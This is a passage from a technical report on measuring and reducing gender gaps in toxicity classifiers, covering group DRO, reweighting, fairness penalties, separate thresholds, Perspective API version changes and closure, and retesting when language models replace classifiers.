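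minimise over models *w* the maximum over groups *i* of *R*ᵢ(*w*)

The algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it faster when the group's loss is high. The version in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) multiplies each weight by exp(0.001 × loss) after every batch. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.3, the first group's weight is 1.8 times the second's after 1,000 batches.

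| Training in *WILDS* | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Toxic and harmless comments balanced | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO on toxic and harmless comments | 90.2% | 69.1% |

Balancing raised accuracy on the worst group by 13 points, and group DRO did no better. Four other methods also used whether a comment mentions Black people, and the best reached 70.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of label and identities, performed about the same as the others.

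The drop in average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8% means about 3,200 more mistakes on the 133,782 test comments. Ordinary training did worst on toxic comments, so balancing mainly reduces missed abuse and increases false flags. *WILDS* gives results by gender only for the model trained with group DRO, so the comparison doesn't show whether either method changed the gender gap.

Group DRO could target gender directly, with one group for each combination of gender and label, four in all. But it gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss, and the WILDS model missed about a quarter of toxic comments while wrongly flagging only about a tenth of harmless ones. Training would probably focus on the missed toxic comments and do little to narrow the gap between false positive rates of 10.0% and 11.6%.

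Surana tested reweighting and group DRO with groups based on both identity and label. Reweighting raised BPSN AUC, for which a low value points to false positives, from 0.880 to 0.940 for women and from 0.865 to 0.925 for men, so the gap between them stayed at 0.015. BNSP AUC, for which a low value points to missed abuse, fell by about 0.10 for both. Reweighting therefore made the classifier less likely to rate comments that mention either gender as toxic.

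Both methods made the classifier worse in other ways. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926 with reweighting and 0.928 with group DRO. The scores also became less reliable as probabilities. The expected calibration error, the average difference between how confident the classifier is and how often it is right, rose from 0.013 to 0.042 with reweighting and 0.134 with group DRO. The ordinary model gave no harmless comments about white, Muslim or gay people a score above 0.99, but the reweighted and group DRO models gave such scores to between 1.5% and 4.3% of them. A site that automatically deletes only the highest-scoring comments would start deleting these. The group DRO results may not apply to the method in general, because Surana's version ended up putting 83% of the weight on comments that mention no identity.

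### A penalty for unequal accuracy

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues instead build the comparison between women and men into the goal of training. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024), which reuses their method, gives a formula that for gender would read

loss = overall error + λ × (error on comments about women − error on comments about men)²

λ sets how much weight the method gives to equality. If the errors are 0.30 and 0.40 and λ is 5, the penalty is 0.05. The method measures error with cross-entropy, which changes smoothly with the scores. Accuracy would not work because it changes only when a comment's score crosses the threshold, so it provides no gradient for training to follow.

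One method weights errors within each gender so that the toxic and harmless labels matter equally. *Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this weighting for tweets in different dialects. In the WILDS comments about women and men, the weighting makes each toxic comment count about six times as much as a harmless one. Equal weighted errors across genders don't guarantee equal accuracy, although Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues treat them as equivalent.

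They tested the method on the WILDS comments that more than half of the raters tagged as female or male, putting comments with both tags in both groups. They kept BERT fixed and trained only a classifier on top of it. Without the penalty, overall accuracy was 84.68%, and it was 3.88 points higher on comments tagged female than on those tagged male. Given the group sizes in the WILDS test set, that implies accuracy of about 86.5% for the female group and 82.6% for the male group.

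The new penalty narrowed the gap by 1.5 points more than CLA, a competing penalty meant to equalize false negative rates, with the same overall accuracy. Since CLA also narrowed the gap, the new penalty must have brought it below about 2.4 points. A third method, which trains the model to keep a second network from predicting the group, reduced accuracy more than either penalty.

A classifier that never flags anything would be right on 85.5% of the same test comments, with a gap of only 1.6 points. It would beat the untreated model on both measures, which makes these results less impressive. Equal accuracy is therefore a weak goal when most comments are harmless. Training can also reach it by making the model less accurate on comments about women.

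To let users pick their own balance, the researchers also trained a network that produces a classifier for any setting of a number α:

α × accuracy loss + (1 − α) × inequality penalty

The parameter α sets the weight on accuracy relative to equality, from 1 (accuracy only) to 0 (equality only). Lowering α from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.25 reduced both the gender gap and overall accuracy, but with the new penalty the gap fell far more than accuracy did. Getting results for all five values took about 260 minutes, compared with 500 for training five separate models. The faster method saves time only if the developer wants at least three settings.

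### Separate thresholds

A developer who can't retrain the classifier can still give comments about women and comments about men different thresholds. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, describe an efficient way to choose them:

1. Score a set of validation comments that have toxicity and gender labels.
2. Sort each gender's comments by score and keep running totals of toxic and harmless ones. The totals give the number of correct and wrong flags at every possible threshold.
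3. Combine every threshold for women with every threshold for men, and calculate the overall performance and the gap for each pair.
4. Among the pairs with an acceptable gap, pick the one that performs best.

With 100 candidate thresholds for each gender, the search covers 10,000 pairs. Comments that mention both genders need their own rule. Adding groups for "both" and "neither" would raise the number of combinations to 100 million, so the search would need a coarser grid.

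The validation comments must be new to the classifier, because large models often make almost no errors on their training data, which leaves no gap to correct. In an example with census data, Delaney and colleagues show a decision tree with no gap in detection rates on its training data but a gap of 8.8 points on new data. Thresholds chosen on validation data reduced that gap to 1.1 points.

New comments arrive without gender labels, so a second classifier must predict which gender each comment mentions, which should be fairly easy because the evidence is in the text. The developer sets thresholds for the predicted groups but measures the gap between the true groups, which accounts for wrong predictions. Delaney and colleagues also show how to merge the two classifiers into a single network.

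For gender, the worst drawback of separate thresholds is their effect on the swap gap. Closing the false positive gap would require a higher threshold for comments about men or a lower one for comments about women. Two versions of a sentence with the same score could then get different decisions because one contains "she". This can also happen as a side effect of other methods, but it is built into separate thresholds.

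Setting a separate threshold for each identity may also fail on small samples. Surana chose each threshold to bring that identity's error rate closer to the rate for comments mentioning no identity. On the test data, the excess error fell from 5.1 to 4.7 points for men but rose from 3.6 to 4.7 for women, so the genders ended up equal mainly because the results for women got worse. Surana blames harmless comments with extremely high scores, but the ordinary model produced very few of those. Chance is a more likely explanation, since the test set had only 566 comments about women, with around 50 errors.

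Referring uncertain comments to moderators requires neither retraining nor gender labels. When Surana's ordinary model declined to classify the 30% of comments it was least sure about, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%, and the excess errors for both genders almost vanished. The same approach failed with group DRO, whose confidence no longer predicted whether it was right. It also helped much less with comments about white people, and *WILDS* cites evidence that it can make results worse for minority groups.

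### Choosing a method

The choice depends on which harm matters most, and it is best to settle that before looking at any results from treated models.

If the main worry is silenced discussion, the relevant measure is the false positive rate on real comments. The level of this rate usually matters more than the gap between genders. With rates of 10.0% for women and 11.6% for men, raising the common threshold until both are halved protects far more harmless comments than equalising them would, but it also misses more abuse. If the remaining gap is still worth closing, oversampling or reweighting by gender and label is the best-supported method. Balancing toxic and harmless comments would silence more discussion.

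To miss less abuse, a site can first try lowering its single threshold for all comments or balancing toxic and harmless comments in the training data. It should compare the two methods at the same overall false positive rate, since balancing may do little that a lower threshold wouldn't. The published results can't show which method best equalises detection between women and men, because every observed detection gap in the table is smaller than the seven-point sampling error of Chen and colleagues' test set.

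If the site wants to treat sentences that differ only in gender the same way, it should use augmentation and avoid separate thresholds. If the observed gap matters too, adding undersampling is worth trying, because augmentation and undersampling together gave the smallest swap gap on BERT and more than halved the observed false positive gap.

Whichever method the developer picks, they should compare the treated and untreated models on overall mistakes as well as the two gaps. Closing the WILDS gap by lowering the rate for men would keep about 14 harmless comments in every 10,000 the site receives from being misclassified as toxic. A method whose new mistakes lower overall accuracy by more than about 0.15 points would therefore add more mistakes than it removes. Equal treatment may justify the extra mistakes, but the site should know how many it is accepting.

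## Repeating the test when a classifier is updated or replaced

A measured gender gap applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested. Retraining changes some scores, so the gap can change even if the threshold stays the same. An update that reduces errors for both genders may narrow the gap in percentage points without changing the ratio between the two error rates, and one that affects female and male words differently could even reverse the gap.

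### How Perspective's scores changed

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of Perspective's updates by rescoring old text. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 sentence beginnings for testing language models. Before September 2020, 21,744 of these prompts scored above 0.5. In February 2023, only 11,676 did, a fall of 46% by these counts (the paper gives 49%). Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

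The updates also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a benchmark that ranks language models, used Perspective to measure how much toxic text each one produces. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text from its 37 models. As a result, 24 models changed rank, including one that moved from 35th to 23rd place.

Jigsaw also replaced the underlying type of model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model for many languages that reads text byte by byte, without a fixed vocabulary. Jigsaw trained it on 38 million labelled records and deployed it in the public API. The 2019 results for the words "female" and "male" came from earlier versions and may not apply to this model.

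Jigsaw's researchers could name the two versions of Perspective they compared in 2019, but outside users can't tell which version they are using. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective provides no public version identifier and no way to keep using an older model. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all. If two testers measure different gender gaps, they therefore can't easily tell whether the difference comes from their methods or from a change to the model between their tests.

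### What remains after Perspective closes

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026. In its closure notice, Jigsaw says there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind now that AI has advanced. It stopped taking requests for access or higher usage limits in February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues argue in a position paper from April 2026, since revised, that researchers should build and govern their own measurement tools instead of depending on a company's. They found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In their view, relying on it caused three problems: researchers made claims the tool could not support, results changed when Jigsaw retrained the model, and nobody outside Jigsaw could explain the biases that researchers measured.

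An outside tester can measure a gender gap in Perspective but can't retrain the model on altered comments or check who labelled its training data, so they can't run the experiments that would separate the possible causes.

A fixed model also has drawbacks, because it won't learn new slurs or lose its old biases. Hartmann and colleagues accept that there were good reasons for retraining, but they object to doing it without version numbers or a record of changes. They also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the amount of criticism doesn't show that it was worse than its closed competitors.

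Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026, have been released so that it can still be studied after the service closes. Each score has a timestamp but no version number. The archive covers almost two million Civil Comments, so a tester can match the scores to the gender labels and compute the observed gap. It also covers template sentences from Dixon and colleagues, which a tester can use to compare the scores for "female" and "male" in otherwise identical text.

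The archive does not list gender-swapped versions of the Civil Comments, so measuring Perspective's swap gap on real comments requires scoring those versions before the service closes. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a comment, so swapping a gender word after that point cannot change the score.

### Open classifiers trained on Jigsaw data

Classifiers trained on the Jigsaw comments remain in use despite Perspective's closure. Hartmann and colleagues call Detoxify, a free software package from Unitary, the most used open alternative. Unitary trained its models on data from Jigsaw's first two contests and a later multilingual one.

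One of these models, Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, is designed to reduce unintended bias towards identities. Researchers still use it. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) used it to score hateful posts that language models had refused to rewrite politely, but they did not test it for a gender gap.

A tester can download an open model and keep it unchanged, but the model's name alone does not identify the version. In September 2021, Unitary replaced the weights of Detoxify's "unbiased" model with those of a model trained on data from the first two contests, but kept the name. The test score rose from 93.64 to 93.74, according to the release notes, but this does not show whether the gender gap changed. The version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also gives different results from the Detoxify package, according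 to the model's page there.

A tester should therefore record where the model came from and exactly which version of its files they used. Hugging Face gives every change to a model's files an identifier that the tester can record, such as 36295dd for one edit to this model's description.

### What changes with a general language model

Some sites will replace Perspective with a general language model that follows written instructions. Users of the Discourse software asked on its forum whether they could switch to such models, and were told they could, through its AI and automation features.

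A Jigsaw-trained classifier learns what counts as toxic from the labelled comments, but for a general language model this depends largely on the prompt, the instructions sent with each comment. A site that rewrites its prompt has therefore changed its classifier and should repeat the test, even if the model is the same. To compare the results with the Jigsaw labels, the prompt also needs to use Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because otherwise some of the model's apparent errors will only reflect a different definition.

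Thresholds are also harder to use with a language model, which may return only a label. Asking it for a confidence score doesn't always help. Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* and found that one gave a confidence of at least 0.9 on 84% of its mistakes, so a higher threshold would remove few of those mistakes. The same comment can also get different labels on different runs if the model's output is partly random.

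A classifier's name may also not show which version is running. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's moderation service, which developers reach under the name "omni-moderation-latest". OpenAI can change the model behind that name. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what AI providers disclose after release, does not count such a name as a version identifier because it requires an identifier to refer to a single model version.

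### The same hateful sentence about different groups

Wang and Song tested whether four language models judge the same sentence differently when only the group it mentions changes. They used HateCheck, a set of short English sentences designed to expose faults in hate speech classifiers. It includes 421 templates worded identically for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless.

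For each template, they compared the error for one group with the average error for the other six. The table shows the results for women in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive figure means more errors on sentences about women.

| Model | Missed hate | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) |
| DeepSeek Flash | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
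| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −1.2 (−2.3 to −0.3) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | +1.4 (−0.5 to 4.2) |

Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women, compared with an average of about five for the other groups. All four models still had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%, so a test of overall performance would not have revealed the problem.

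The differences between groups in false positives mostly shrank towards zero when the sentences had the same wording. Across the whole test set, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives on Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. With only 96 harmless templates, one changed decision moves a group's rate by about a point, so the test could easily miss small differences.

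The models' written explanations suggest a reason for the missed hate. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of 30 templates, though they may not reflect how the model produced its classifications. All four models also classified general insults such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, so they did not consistently exclude personal abuse from that category.

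Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not clearly reduce the excess of missed hate against women. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In some of Hy4's responses, the reason given was that immigrants were not on the list. A change to the prompt can therefore widen one gap without closing the one it was meant to fix.

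Men are not one of the seven groups, so these results don't show whether a model misses hate against women more often than hate against men. The results also may not apply to toxicity, because a hostile remark about one woman can be toxic without attacking women as a group.

### How the definition changes errors about men

A study of Arabic comments shows how much the definition in a prompt can matter for text about men. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three dialects. Three native speakers of each comment's dialect judged whether it was sexist, following instructions that defined sexism as directed at women.

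The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra classify 1,347 test comments using two definitions of sexism, one that matched the raters' instructions and one that was gender-neutral. They tried each prompt with and without 24 labelled examples and ran every version three times. The table gives the average number of comments wrongly flagged as sexist.

| Definition in the prompt | Without examples | With examples |
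|---|---|---|
| Gender-neutral | 269.7 | 238.0 |
| Raters' own | 235.3 | 206.3 |

Using the raters' definition cut false positives by about 13% and changed the share of sexist comments caught by only about one percentage point. Adding examples cut a similar number of false positives, so a record of the prompt should include any examples.

One researcher sorted, by the kind of comment, false positives that GPT-5.6 Terra produced both with and without examples but that two smaller models trained on the raters' labels did not. Criticism of men made up 22 of the 115 false positives under the gender-neutral definition and 1 of the 89 under the raters' definition. This drop of 21 accounts for most of the total drop of 26 in this selection.

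Many of the 22 may have been reasonable answers to the gender-neutral question, but they counted as errors because the raters had answered a narrower one. A tester who measured the gender gap with the wrong definition could therefore conclude that the model was too harsh on comments about men, when the prompt and the labels were based on different definitions. Bazaid and Zubiaga do not report separate false positive rates for comments about women and men, so the size of the effect on a gender gap is unknown.

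Classifiers with similar overall scores can also make different kinds of errors. On macro-F1, which combines precision and detection for both labels, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 and one of the smaller trained models scored 0.77. But GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were mostly comments it wrongly flagged, including religious advice about modest dress, while the smaller models more often missed sexism that contained no open insult. A site that replaced one with the other might see little change in its overall score but a large change in which comments it removed.

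These two studies tested other systems on hate speech and sexism, and neither measured a gap between women and men in toxicity, so they don't show how Jigsaw-trained classifiers behave. The gaps found in Jigsaw-trained classifiers also can't be used to predict the gap in a language model that replaces one.

### A procedure for repeating the test

The test needs repeating after any change to the model, the prompt or the threshold.

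1. Choose the test comments once, with their toxicity and gender labels, and save both the originals and the gender-swapped versions. Civil Comments has been public since 2019, so a language model may have seen the comments and their labels in training. Adding some newly collected and labelled comments helps check for this.
2. Record the exact model version, the date, the settings and the full prompt, and save every score or label. If a service has no fixed version, score a small control set regularly, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, and repeat the whole test if those scores change.
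3. Measure the false positive and false negative rates for women and men on the original comments, then measure the swap gap on the paired versions.
4. If the classifier gives usable scores, test every threshold the site uses, plus one that gives the new classifier the same overall false positive rate as the old one. If it gives only labels, run the test several times and try a few reasonable wordings of the same definition.
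5. Calculate an interval for each gap and for the change from the old classifier to the new one. When resampling, keep all the runs for a comment together. Testing both classifiers on the same comments makes the change easier to detect. If they disagree on 5% of the harmless comments in the WILDS test set, the change in the false positive gap has a margin of about ±0.5 points, compared with ±1.0 for separate samples of that size.
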